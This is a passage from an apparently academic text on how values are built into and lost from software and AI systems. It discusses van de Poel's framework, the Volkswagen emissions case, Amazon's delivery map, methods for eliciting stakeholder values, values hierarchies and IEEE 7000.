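When the realised value differs from the intended one, the right fix depends on whether the design embodies the intended value. If it does, the home can change how people use the locks, for instance by persuading residents not to post their codes beside the lift. If it does not, better habits will not be enough and the design has to change, as with a lock that stays open all day after the first visit.

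Sometimes a system does what its designers wanted but also causes harm they did not foresee. They then have to revise the intended values as well as the system. For example, if an AI system turns out to discriminate, van de Poel would have its designers add fair treatment to their aims and redesign the system accordingly.

Changing how people use an artefact can also change its design. Van de Poel regards an artefact as a physical structure together with a use plan, which describes how people should use it. If the night staff agree to knock and wait before typing a code, and teach this to new colleagues, they change the use plan and so redesign the lock, even though its physical structure stays the same.

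### Systems that lose their values

Unlike dikes, AI systems adapt to what they encounter. In van de Poel's terms, a system "disembodies" a value when it adapts so far that it no longer serves that value under normal circumstances. Suppose the care home buys adaptive locks that at first open only when a resident approves the visitor. To reduce waiting, they learn to recognise visitors whom residents usually approve, and after some months they open for the cleaner without a resident's approval. The residents have then lost privacy, even though the designers built it in and nobody misused the locks.

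Systems that acquire values from their surroundings are more exposed, because they may start with none built in. *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024) describes Tay, a Microsoft bot that learned habits of speech from Twitter users. Internet trolls coordinated to feed it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets.

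Van de Poel's main advice is to monitor realised values for as long as a system runs and to redesign it when they drift. Designers can also limit what a system may learn, or make some of its rules unchangeable, such as a rule that the lock always asks. A system could also represent values explicitly and reason about them. It might then uphold a value in circumstances nobody planned for, but only as well as its representation of the value allows. Van de Poel sees something of a paradox in systems that seem to need much less human intervention but still require continuous human oversight to keep their values.

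### The chain of gaps

Van de Poel's distinctions start with the values designers intend, but two other kinds of values come before these. Stakeholders hold values whether or not anyone has asked about them. Organisations also state values, in advertisements and codes of conduct, that their designers may not pursue. Language models can also produce statements of values that they do not apply. The full chain therefore has five kinds of values (held, stated, intended, embodied and realised), each of which may differ from the next.

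| Value | What it is | How a gap can open after it |
|---|---|---|
| Held | What stakeholders consider important | The organisation does not ask, or announces something else |
| Stated | What the organisation says it stands for | Its designers pursue another aim |
| Intended | What the designers aim at | The design does not achieve it |
| Embodied | What the design serves under proper use | People use the system differently, or conditions change |
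| Realised | What results in actual use | Stakeholders find that it is not what they value |

Each of the care home's three failures occurs at a different link in this chain. If R is wrong, intended values differ from held ones; if S is weak, embodied values differ from intended ones; and if D is false, realised values differ from embodied ones. One way to avoid a weak S is to use van de Poel's values hierarchy, which links a value to design requirements through norms. The formula leaves out stated values, because a company can state a value without writing any requirement for it. Designers can also serve a value that their employer has never stated, so not every project passes through every link.

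### Volkswagen: stated but not intended

Whittle and colleagues contrasted Volkswagen's emissions software with the company's talk of responsibility. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, from January 2017, includes a statement of facts, which the company accepted as true, that shows how the contradiction arose. In 2006, supervisors in engine development realised that they could not build a diesel car that met strict new US limits on nitrogen oxides and also attracted enough customers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the driving pattern of the official laboratory test. The car kept within the limits during a test, but on the road it switched to another mode and sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the standard allowed. (The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a figure of up to 40 times.) Volkswagen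 marketed the cars as "clean diesel". About 585,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche vehicles sold in the United States had such software.

Clean air was therefore a stated value, but the supervisors intended to produce a car that would sell and pass the test, and the design served that aim well. Because the gap was between the stated and the intended values, a reviewer who compared the software only with its designers' aims would have found little wrong.

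In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. If they were right, those cars were running more cleanly than the designers intended. The engineers corrected this by making the cars start in road mode and having the software use the angle of the steering wheel to detect a test, since nobody steers on a laboratory rig. Van de Poel's repairs bring a system closer to its intended values, whatever those are. The change also fits Miller's test, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for linking exhaust treatment to steering in this way.

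Not all the engineers shared the intention. One warned in May 2006 that the function was pure "cycle-beating" and could not be used as it stood, and others objected that autumn. In November a supervisor heard what the software was for, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In a case like this, the intended value is the one chosen by the person with the authority to overrule the others.

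Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements, the Department of Justice announced. A spokeswoman told reporters that the misconduct "went against all of the values Volkswagen holds so dear", according to The Local. The supervisors' decisions are better evidence of what this project was for than her statement, though it may be true of many people at Volkswagen. The remedies therefore went beyond the engines. Volkswagen created a management board post for legal and compliance work, reorganised its whistleblower system, and accepted an outside monitor for up to three years.

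### Amazon: a gap that nobody seems to have planned

In April 2016 Bloomberg published an analysis of where Amazon offered same-day delivery to members of Prime, its subscription service. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes how Bloomberg's graphics team found the served ZIP codes in the source code of Amazon's web page and looked up each area's racial make-up in census survey data. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a served area, although every member paid the same $99 a year. In Boston, the service covered the ZIP codes on all sides of Roxbury but not Roxbury itself, where about 59% of residents were black.

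Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury* quotes an Amazon vice-president as saying, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero." According to GeekWire, the company had first looked for ZIP codes with many Prime members, and Bloomberg reported no evidence that it chose areas by race. Amazon's explanation is compatible with the disparity because many American cities are segregated, so a rule that doesn't use race can still divide people by it. Consumerist's *In 6 Cities, Amazon Same-Day Delivery Available In More White ZIP Codes* (2016) adds that a company may not notice such a pattern until it is in place, unless someone inside is looking for it.

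Bloomberg compared the result with Amazon's promise of an "egalitarian shopping experience". Shahin and colleagues say the service was designed to provide that experience, which would put the gap between intended and realised values. The reporting suggests an earlier gap, between the equality Amazon stated and the intentions of the people who drew the map, who seem to have aimed to reach many paying members quickly. On van de Poel's account, the map embodied neither equality nor discrimination. Residents of Roxbury, who still had no deliveries, might reasonably consider that irrelevant.

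The diagnosis affects the repair. Applying the old rule more carefully would have changed nothing, because equal coverage was not part of its purpose. Amazon had to revise its aim. Within days of the analysis, it agreed to serve all of Boston, as Fortune (2016) reported. It then promised to cover every ZIP code in the 27 cities that had the service, and to enter no new region until it had a carrier for every ZIP code there, according to The Verge's *Amazon same day delivery racial bias pledge*. The rule about new regions would build equal coverage into later decisions, but the pledge is only a stated value until Amazon makes the deliveries.

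### Values produced together with technology

Johnson and Verdicchio think it is a mistake to say that designers put values into a system, and they criticise van de Poel by name. In their view, values cannot be "in" the code, because values are social ideas that people keep reinterpreting and code is a string of zeros and ones. They favour co-production, the idea that technology and society shape each other. The chatbot Tay, for example, reflected the racism of the people who taught it and extended the meaning of "racism" by providing a new kind of instance.

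They also discuss an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker with an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisement was deliberately gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The social network auctioned each chance to show an advertisement, and companies selling products bid more for young women's attention, which made women more expensive to reach. The bias came from the code, the bidders and the consumer market together.

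Johnson and Verdicchio also use the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. If it intercepts every missile, the value of defending Israeli lives is intended, embodied and realised. If Hamas then finds a tactic that gets through, the design has not changed, so they ask whether the value is now disembodied and whether Hamas disembodied it. They add that other people see the same system as hegemony rather than protection.

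Van de Poel has a good reply to much of this. His 2020 account treats an AI system as a combination of devices, people, institutions, software agents and the coded rules that govern those agents, so it does not confine values to code. The whole system embodies a value if it serves that value because of components that people designed for that purpose. The advertising system does not embody equal access, because no part of it made access equal. Changing the auction rules might do more to equalise access than rewriting the delivery algorithm.

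Iron Dome resembles a dike facing a higher flood than its builders planned for. The dike still embodies safety against the floods they had in mind, but it does not realise safety in this one. If such floods become normal, it needs rebuilding. The weak point in this reply is the phrase "appropriate circumstances", since designers could excuse almost any failure by calling the circumstances inappropriate. Requirements engineers can partly remedy this by writing down their domain assumptions in advance so that others can challenge them.

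Van de Poel has to concede more about changing values, and largely has. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, a Delft group that includes van de Poel, accept that existing design approaches tend to settle the relevant values once and treat them as static. Technology can itself change values. Explainability became a value in response to the opaqueness of machine learning, according to van de Poel (2022) in *Understanding technology-induced value change*. Similarly, an electronic lock might embody privacy when privacy means keeping intruders out. But if the lock records every visit, residents may start to want a say over who reads the record, and the lock would no longer embody privacy as they understand it. A claim that a system embodies a value therefore needs to specify a date and whose understanding of the value it refers to.

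The remaining disagreement is mostly about wording. Johnson and Verdicchio allow engineers to say that a line of code instantiates a value if it helps them work. They object to saying so in public because it suggests that better code will solve the problem. The Volkswagen case supports their objection, since without the test-detection code the cars would have failed the test and supervisors would still have wanted to sell them.

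## Finding out what stakeholders value

Engineers have to find out what stakeholders value before they can write requirements that express it. Of the 51 published methods for handling values in software that Shahin and colleagues surveyed, 31 try to capture values from stakeholders or other sources. Some engineers hand out questionnaires, while others read interviews closely, hold workshops, or consult a project's existing models.

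### Questionnaires and card sorts

Proynova, Paech and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the Influence of Personal Values on Requirements*, used the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard instrument from psychology. Respondents rate 57 items on a nine-point scale, which takes about 15 minutes. The engineer averages the ratings for each of Schwartz's ten values, ranks the values, and keeps each person's top two.

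To turn a ranking into a requirement, the engineer needs a table of the features that people with a given value tend to want, which Proynova and colleagues call a reference model. Suppose many of a hospital's users value self-direction, and the table associates that value with extra information about treatments. The engineer might then propose adding a link to such information on the prescription screen and ask the stakeholders whether they want it.

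No such table existed, so the researchers drafted one from the answers of three physicians in Heidelberg and four nurses in Freiburg, who also rated features of software they already used. The physicians gave identical ratings to nine of their 14 features, whatever their values. Two considered printing prescriptions indispensable, but the third did not. The third was also the only one whose top two values included hedonism, so the draft table links hedonism to a particular view of printing. Proynova and colleagues state that these links are only illustrations and that none is statistically significant. The study shows that hospital staff can complete the forms, but not that their values predict what they want from software.

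Some users were also wary of disclosing their values. For them, the researchers devised a questionnaire in which staff rate how much they like each of their work tasks. One physician disliked only five of the 43 tasks, but three of those were among the four documentation tasks. This suggests that the physician dislikes paperwork in particular and that software might help with it. *Accounting for Values in Design* (Detweiler, 2016) describes a related technique in which engineers estimate people's values from their task preferences. This avoids awkward questions, but people may reveal their values without realising it.

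Rating scales also let respondents call everything important. A Q-sort prevents this. Each participant arranges cards with statements on them in a grid that has only a few spaces at either end, so ranking one statement high means moving another down. Emily Winter and colleagues at Lancaster University designed a Values Q-sort for software practitioners and tried it with 12 of them in 2018. The method produces a ranking from each person and their reasons for it. The researchers compared the rankings statistically and found three typical profiles, though 12 people are too few to show how common each profile is.

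### Interviews and workshops

Sarah Thew and Alistair Sutcliffe start from ordinary requirements interviews instead. Their method, called value-based requirements engineering, is unrelated to economic value. The analyst uses tables of values, motivations (long-term personal goals) and emotions, with suggestions for how to recognise each one and what it might imply for the project. Emotions serve mainly as clues. For example, a stakeholder who misses meetings and gives noncommittal replies may be afraid of losing their job to the new system.

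The analyst begins with a list of hunches about what matters to the stakeholders, marks passages in the interview notes that support or contradict them, and revises the list after each round. This process produces requirements, as well as advice on running the project, such as which disagreements need negotiation.

Four analysts tried the method in their own workplaces and kept diaries. One was working on a website where scientists would share information about their research, and he suspected they would want to hide it from rivals. He added questions about this to his interviews and was surprised that most of the scientists were happy to share, partly because it would help novices design their first studies. He also learned that the funders regarded biological samples as public property, while the researchers feared that sharing details of them would reveal unpublished work. All four analysts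 could name something they had changed because of the method. But nobody compared their projects with similar ones run without it, and three of the four found the full procedure time-consuming.

Detweiler and Maaike Harbers designed the Value Story workshop to produce user stories, a format programmers already use. A user story is a sentence stating what someone in a given role wants from a system and why. Participants list the stakeholders, name values for each, and describe a concrete situation in which each value matters. They then work out what the stakeholder would need in that situation, and the organisers write one user story for each need. A user story for the care home might read, "As a resident, I want to approve each visitor, so that my privacy is supported when staff come to clean."

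The concrete situation is the most useful part of the procedure because it can show what a stakeholder means by a value. Detweiler points out that privacy can mean that nobody else sees a user's stored information or that the user can operate the system alone, and the two meanings require different features.

The first workshop was for IQmulus, a European project to make large geographical datasets useful to people who make decisions about floods and other emergencies. In four hours, nine participants identified 13 groups of stakeholders but had time to analyse only three. From these they produced 31 values, 50 situations and 94 user stories. They recorded two opposite needs under job security for the officials who make the decisions. An official might want to know how uncertain the information is, or might prefer not to know, so that responsibility stays with the technical experts. A questionnaire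 would probably have recorded only that officials value job security.

The workshop's designers later compared its user stories with those from ordinary requirements workshops. The value-based stories incorporated values significantly better, and raters considered them valuable to the end user. They did less well on size, testability, and how easily a team could estimate the work. The designers concluded that someone must translate the stories into use cases, which describe step by step how people will use a system, before a team can plan with them.

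### Reading values from goal models

Engineers may also want to recover values from requirements that others have already collected. Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Identifying human values from goal models*, using requirements from Pharaon, a European project with 40 partners that develops technology to help older adults stay healthy and independent. Its teams had drawn "motivational" goal models, which show what a system should do, what qualities it should have, and how people in each role should feel when using it. For instance, an older adult managing their health should feel empowered, and a relative caring for them should feel informed.

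The researchers took six models with 46 of these emotional goals from trials in Italy, Slovenia and the Netherlands. Five analysts separately matched each goal to Schwartz's values, then settled their differences in discussions led by a social scientist who knew the theory well. They found 79 occurrences of values, covering nine of Schwartz's ten. Security accounted for 20 and self-direction for 15.

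The same emotional goal can reflect different values for different stakeholders. The analysts linked "informed" to self-direction and security for older adults, who want to understand their own health. For relatives, they linked it to benevolence and power, because relatives need information to help and also need some control over people and resources. The value labels can also mislead. The most frequent items under security were "healthy" and "sense of belonging", which are not what programmers mean by security.

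Iqbal and colleagues had not yet validated the results with the people who would use the system. Their analysts worked from models that project teams had built from their own interpretations of what stakeholders told them, so the analysts could agree with each other and still miss something the teams had left out. Tradition, for example, does not appear in the counts. It may have little to do with managing one's health, or nobody may have raised it when the teams collected the requirements.

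### What people profess and what they do

Psychologists study values at three levels. At the system level, they look at how a person's values relate to one another, as in Schwartz's circle. At the abstract level, they look at what a single value, such as privacy, means to the person. At the instantiation level, they look at particular acts and situations in which the value applies, such as a cleaner entering a bedroom while its owner is out. The Schwartz questionnaire covers the system level, while a user story with a concrete situation covers the instantiation level. In a Q-sort, the ranking covers the system level, and participants' explanations can cover the other two.

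The main weakness of eliciting values in the abstract is that people can profess a value without giving anything up for it, so their answers are a poor guide to how they will act. Proynova and colleagues explain that values influence behaviour only indirectly, through people's attitudes to particular things, and that other factors shape those attitudes too. A resident who ranks privacy first on a questionnaire may still post a door code beside the lift because they are more worried about forgetting it. Two residents who rank privacy first may also disagree about whether the cleaner is an intruder.

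Concrete scenarios reduce this problem but don't remove it. A project on software that looks for early signs of dementia in how older people use their computers also used Thew and Sutcliffe's method. In interviews with 13 people aged 67 to 89, most expected to feel fear and worry if the software sent them an alert, but ten said they could not realistically imagine how they would react. They were clearer about wanting control over their data, so the team added a requirement for a button to stop the recording.

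None of the studies described so far checked whether people later acted on the values the researchers recorded. Until a study does, engineers would be safer treating an elicited value as a hypothesis and watching what people do with a prototype before basing much of the software on that value.

### Whose answers count

Engineers who rely on their own sense of what matters may not notice that other people have different priorities. Members of a homogeneous group tend to assume that everyone shares the group's opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) gave three groups of people in the United States the same survey to test how far AI practitioners differ from the public in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*.

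| Group | How the researchers found them | Took part | Kept after attention checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | A survey company matched the sample to the census | 743 | 516 |
| Crowdworkers | An online platform for small paid tasks | 755 | 607 |
| AI practitioners | An open call on Twitter, and mailing lists at a large technology company | 175 | 140 |

Respondents first chose the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. They then rated values in hypothetical settings: a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting whether applicants will repay loans, a company matching advertisements to viewers, and a streaming service recommending films. Finally, they said which value developers should put first when two conflicted.

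In the public sample, 76% put safety among their five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most values as less important in the particular settings. After allowing for the setting and respondents' backgrounds, this difference was modest, at most about 0.1 on a scale where a typical member of the public scored around 0.8.

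All three groups put privacy above performance, and safety above both autonomy and transparency. They were least settled on whether to put fairness or performance first, and the public split almost evenly. Respondents favoured performance at the clinic and the streaming service, but fairness at the bank and in advertising. A company that asked only whether people value fairness would learn little about what to do in any of these cases.

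Part of the gap comes from who works in AI. Women and black respondents rated most values as more important than others did, and both groups were less common among the practitioners. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Political views explain about 27% of the difference over fairness, because 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public. People who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance, so an engineer cannot infer someone's priorities from that person's history.

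The practitioners were volunteers, many of whom answered a call on social media, so they may not be typical of their profession. The 12 values came largely from published AI ethics guidelines, and respondents could rank them but not easily add others. Even so, the results are good evidence that a development team should not substitute its own priorities for the public's. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that practitioners should have to justify a design choice that goes against a widely held preference, though they do not want majorities to decide, since a popular preference can still be wrong.

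### Power and people who are hard to reach

A representative sample of the public can still omit the people a particular system affects most. Many of them are indirect stakeholders, who never use the system but live with its results. The Value Story workshop includes indirect stakeholders among those whose values participants consider, and the IQmulus participants wrote user stories for residents of areas at risk of flooding. But these participants came from mapping, marine and engineering institutes and a regional government, so the values in those stories were the ones they assumed residents held.

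People within an organisation may be easy to find but reluctant to speak. One of the four analysts who tried Thew and Sutcliffe's method was collecting requirements from nurses and an outside research organisation, and the meetings were noticeably tense. He identified inequality between the participants and a fear of seeming incompetent as possible causes. He realised that the nurses' dependence on external staff during data collection was holding up agreement, and prepared requirements that dealt with some of these conflicts.

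Employees may also doubt that speaking openly will help them. Proynova and colleagues offer, as a low-effort option, a rule that business goals always override requirements based on users' values. Under that rule, staff would disclose something personal and still be overruled whenever it conflicted with a business goal.

*REConnect* (Damian, Ghimire and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to reach people outside organisations. It draws on 26 community projects that University of Victoria student teams carried out in Canada and Nepal. *REConnect* argues that Thew and Sutcliffe's method suits organisations, where analysts can identify the stakeholders and schedule interviews. In a community with reasons to distrust outsiders, engineers have to earn trust before people will say what matters to them. The framework's two further principles are that engineers should design together with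 the people affected and give them a lasting role in running the system.

One team of students worked with a hospital in rural Nepal that was chronically short of blood. They had planned an app for donors to register themselves. After travelling to the district and spending time on the hospital's wards, they learned that many people feared that giving blood would weaken them or shorten their lives, and that few were comfortable with digital tools. They also learned how much depended on the ward leaders, local political figures who would not have appeared on a chart of the hospital's staff. In the revised design, the hospital sends requests for blood to the ward leaders, who contact donors personally.

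Another team, in British Columbia, planned a mobile app to help women fleeing violence find a place in a shelter. The women explained that most of them had no mobile phone, and that a digital trace could lead an abuser to them. The team abandoned the app and built a website for shelter staff that used pseudonyms and had settings to hide vulnerable shelters. Damian and colleagues observe that designing with stakeholders is often most useful for eliminating requirements.

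These accounts are persuasive about what the teams would otherwise have missed, but they are a weaker test of the framework, because the researchers coordinated and mentored the projects themselves and no project tried ordinary elicitation for comparison. The researchers presented the principles to community partners from four projects, two of which had supplied the main case studies, and the partners agreed with the principles. The partner from the shelter project warned that without trust, people may "go along to get along" and accept a design that does not meet their needs.

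Relying on local leaders also carries a risk. They can reach people who would turn outsiders away, but they have their own interests, and a villager may find it harder to refuse a ward leader than to ignore an app. Engineers who work through these leaders still need to hear from the donors separately.

Building trust also takes time that few commercial projects allow. In a third project, a language-learning tool for an Inuit community in the Canadian Arctic, building the relationship took about 18 months, and the first few months consisted mostly of exchanging texts with teenagers about their lives. Mining app reviews or asking a language model to stand in for stakeholders is far quicker, but the women who changed the shelter project had good reason to leave no digital trace, and most would never have written an app review.

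## Turning values into requirements

Researchers use the term "operationalisation" for turning a value into something developers can build and test. A resident who tells an engineer that privacy matters leaves engineers to decide what the software should do. They need a way to make these decisions one at a time and to check afterwards that the result still serves the value.

### The values hierarchy

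In 2013, Van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a diagram for turning values into design requirements. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers move down it by specification, which makes each item more definite, and move up it by asking what each item is for.

His main example is housing for laying hens. As the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes it, the value is animal welfare. One norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and another is that there should be laying nests. Designers can specify the norm about space as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, with a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check both figures with a tape measure. (The floor area is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper.)

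In the other direction, the 450 cm² are required for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of animal welfare. Van de Poel distinguishes this relation from giving reasons. Reasons can run down the hierarchy as well as up, since it makes sense to say that animal welfare is a value partly because hens should have enough space. But welfare is not sought for the sake of floor area. Designers who know what a requirement is for can look for a different one that serves the same norm better. If they cannot identify a purpose, they may be able to drop the requirement.

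For the value of user autonomy, IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on farming technology, gives both a command and a prohibition: choose the option that supports users' autonomy, and do not steer their decisions. The resulting requirements are that the system always shows the available options, gives information about each, and sets out the pros and cons. (Engineers can also write norms in formal languages that software can check.)

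### Why nobody can deduce a requirement from a value

The norm "hens should have enough living space" does not logically entail a requirement of 450 cm² per hen. The number also depends on facts about hens, such as how much room they need to turn round, and on a judgement about how much of what they need is enough. Someone can therefore accept both the value and the norm but reject the number without contradiction. Each step of specification adds content, and whoever adds it is responsible for it.

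In slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel separates the conceptualisation of values from their specification. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means in general, and is largely philosophical work. Specification makes the value definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context, and requires knowledge of that context. For example, scientists who study animal behaviour tend to conceive of welfare as the fulfilment of needs that animals have in natural circumstances. Van de Poel notes that philosophers might object, since killing would hardly be part of human welfare even if people in natural circumstances had felt a need for it. Welfare could instead mean how animals feel, which researchers might measure by the animals' stress. These two conceptions could lead to different norms, since a hen that has never scratched in sand might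 still show no sign of stress.

The lecture report from the Delft Design for Values Institute criticises the three-level diagram for omitting conceptualisation, and proposes adding it as a fourth level between values and norms. It supports this with an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum. Designers of a hospital records system who have to protect privacy might restrict each field of data to authorised staff. A critic who understands privacy as control over information about oneself would start from a system that only the patient can access. Since neither party has made an engineering error, and no test of the access controls would show that they disagree, the extra level seems well worth having for software.

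Van de Poel also sets conditions for an adequate specification. Each norm has to be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together have to be sufficient for responding to it properly. Meeting a requirement, in turn, has to count as an instance of meeting the norm. Enough living space is an appropriate response to animal welfare, but not a sufficient one. According to *Production form*, a page from Sweden's public procurement agency, Upphandlingsmyndigheten, researchers established in the mid-1990s that being able to lay eggs in a nest box, sit on perches and bathe in sand mattered more to a hen's welfare than the housing system. A bare cage could therefore meet the space requirement without providing any of the three.

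These conditions identify the points designers should argue about but do not settle the argument. Van de Poel suggests also using the hierarchy to help settle it. Stakeholders asked separately may draw up quite different hierarchies, and comparing them shows whether people disagree about what the value means, about a norm, or only about a number. If an egg producer and an animal welfare campaigner agree on everything down to "enough living space", their dispute is much smaller than one about what welfare is.

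Designers start drawing the hierarchy after somebody has decided what to build, so it doesn't help them judge that decision. When someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all, Van de Poel agreed that the question was important but said that his approach did not cover it. A careful set of requirements can also make the decision to build something look better than it is.

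### A requirement that passes its test

The care home's engineers might work down from privacy like this, using the extra level.

| Level | At the care home |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy |
| Conceptualisation | A resident's say over who comes into the room |
| Norm | Staff should enter only with the resident's permission, except in an emergency |
| Requirement | Unless the emergency alarm is on, the door opens to staff only after the resident presses "Approve" on a bedside panel |
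| Test | A tester makes 200 requests, approves 100 and ignores or refuses the rest; the door opens for exactly the 100 approved |

Each row is specific enough to build from, and the last is a pass-or-fail test. Suppose, though, that the panel chimes every ten seconds until someone presses "Approve", and that it shows only the word "Staff". Residents soon learn that approving is the quickest way to stop the noise. The lock still passes all 200 trials, because the trials don't test how the chime affects a resident who is trying to sleep. The home's records show that residents approved every visit, but the residents have no more say over who comes in than they had before.

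The fault lies in the step from the norm to the requirement. A resident who presses a button to stop a noise is not giving permission, so meeting this requirement does not amount to meeting the norm. Engineers could equally describe the fault as a false domain assumption, namely that a press expresses permission. More trials of the same kind would not reveal it. The engineers would have to go back and ask what "permission" involves, which would give them two further requirements, that the panel show who is asking and why, and that it stay silent for half an hour after a refusal. It would also help to ask residents from time to time whether anyone has come in against their wishes.

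*Design for values* (2024), a handbook chapter, describes a process in which designers specify the values, test prototypes to check whether the design embodies them, and then monitor the product for side effects. Monitoring is necessary because a component can meet its requirement while the larger system fails. The Delft Design for Values Institute gives the example of efficient light bulbs, which did not bring the expected environmental benefits because buyers put more lamps in more places.

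### Values in goal models

A hierarchy shows where a requirement came from, but not how rival designs compare. To compare designs, engineers can add the value to a goal model and choose which kind of element represents it.

An analyst who treats privacy as a softgoal can note that the bedside panel helps it and a shared door code hurts it, then weigh these effects against those on other qualities, such as quick service. A design that hurts privacy can still be chosen if it helps enough other qualities.

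Making the value a hard constraint prevents that. The analyst writes a goal with a clear criterion, such as "staff enter only with approval", and makes it a child in an AND-refinement, so a design must satisfy it to achieve the parent goal. However, the constraint gives designers no reason to do better than the minimum, since the chiming panel and a considerate one both satisfy it.

For most important values, it makes sense to use both a constraint and a softgoal. The constraint sets a minimum that every design must meet, whatever its other benefits, and a softgoal such as "residents feel in control of their rooms" lets engineers rank the designs that meet it. This matches the distinction Jureta and colleagues draw between compulsory requirements and preferences. Testers check the constraint and can use the softgoal to see what it was meant to approximate.

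It also matters which stakeholder's boundary the analyst places the value in. Placing privacy in the resident's boundary leads to questions about visitors, while placing it only in the manager's may well turn it into compliance with data protection law.

The right refinement may also depend on the domain assumptions. Suppose a supermarket wants its online shop to be fair. While stocks are plentiful, it can let everyone buy what they like. In a shortage, fairness might mean setting the same limit for every shopper or letting older and disabled people order first. A goal model can show these as alternatives, each tied to the conditions in which it applies, but it cannot determine which is fair.

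### Value tactics and links to code

Engineers with a good goal model still have to work out what to build. For qualities such as reliability, software architects have a stock of known solutions. One is the "heartbeat", a signal that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *Supporting value-aware software engineering through traceability and value tactics* (Wohlrab, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar stock of "value tactics", which are design decisions that generally support a given value and that engineers can reuse across systems.

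"Aligning Software with Stakeholder Values as a Requirements Engineering Problem" illustrates how to turn values into requirements with ChatApp, an imaginary application for messaging friends, arranging meetings and describing health symptoms, in which AI chatbots sometimes take part. Stakeholders first choose relevant values from a model such as Schwartz's and break them down into subvalues, because a value such as benevolence can mean different things to different people. They rank the subvalues and distribute them among personas, which are fictional but realistic descriptions of users. Conflicting subvalues go to different personas so that each persona is believable. The engineers then select tactics.

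| Subvalue | Tactics for ChatApp |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Tell users explicitly about the use of AI; describe where data comes from; anonymise transactions |
| Privacy | Keep user information private by default; disclose what personal data the app stores |
| Independence | Let users determine the workflow |

The engineers derive detailed requirements from each tactic in the usual way and record a link at every step. For example, they might turn the tactic of telling users about AI into a requirement that every message a chatbot writes carries a visible label. They would link the requirement to the code that adds the label and to a test that checks for it. If a developer removes the label a year later to save space on small screens, the test fails, and the developer can follow the links from the test back to the requirement, the tactic and the value of honesty. Without the links, the developer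 might reasonably delete the test as well.

Tactics may not be as general as the proposal implies. It lists anonymity under honesty because people can then share opinions without fearing the consequences, but anonymity also makes it easier to lie. In the part of ChatApp where users describe symptoms, anonymity might stop a nurse from following up an urgent case. If specification always depends on context, a catalogue can offer engineers candidate tactics but cannot guarantee that a tactic serves its value in their system. The proposal is a vision paper, and nobody had built ChatApp or compiled the catalogue. It lists as open questions how detailed such a catalogue should be, who should maintain it, and what effect the approach has on software.

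### IEEE 7000, step by step

The most complete procedure for getting from values to requirements is a technical standard, IEEE 7000-2021. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, approved it in June 2021 after five years of work. The working group had by then replied to more than a thousand comments on its drafts, according to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), bears the number 24748-7000 and went through a fast-track procedure for adopting IEEE standards. Sarah Spiekermann, the working group's vice-chair, calls the method value-based engineering. (It is different from both Thew and Sutcliffe's value-based requirements engineering and the older value-based software engineering.)

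A project begins by exploring the context. The team identifies the people the system will affect, studies whether the system is feasible, and writes a concept of operations, which describes how the system should work from its users' point of view. *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (Winkler, 2023) gives the example of a mapping system that people could use to track their relatives. The team should discover that possibility at this stage, before writing any requirements.

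The team and a broad group of stakeholders then elicit values by answering three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, set them out:

- Utilitarianism: what good and bad effects on values would the system have if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to the character of those affected in the long term?
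- Duty ethics: which of the team members' own principles, important enough to preserve in society, would it affect?

Where the local culture has another ethical or spiritual tradition, the team can add a question from that.

The team groups the answers into clusters. Each cluster contains a core value, which people want for its own sake, and the specific qualities that support or undermine it. Users of a voice assistant might say that nobody should record them without authorisation or sell their recordings, and both statements belong in the privacy cluster. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so analysts complete each cluster using the law and the philosophical literature.

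Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters using seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking by their own principles. They also compare the ranking with laws and international agreements. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate the need for this comparison with a system that tracks customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a published list of values named privacy as the system's main ethical issue. Other students, who skipped the list and talked to the shop's elderly customers, concluded that help from staff mattered most and that the customers would readily share their location to get it. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as evidence that lists bias people, though the difference could just as well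 come from talking to the customers. Comparing the ranking with the law would move privacy back up, but it does much less for values that no law protects.

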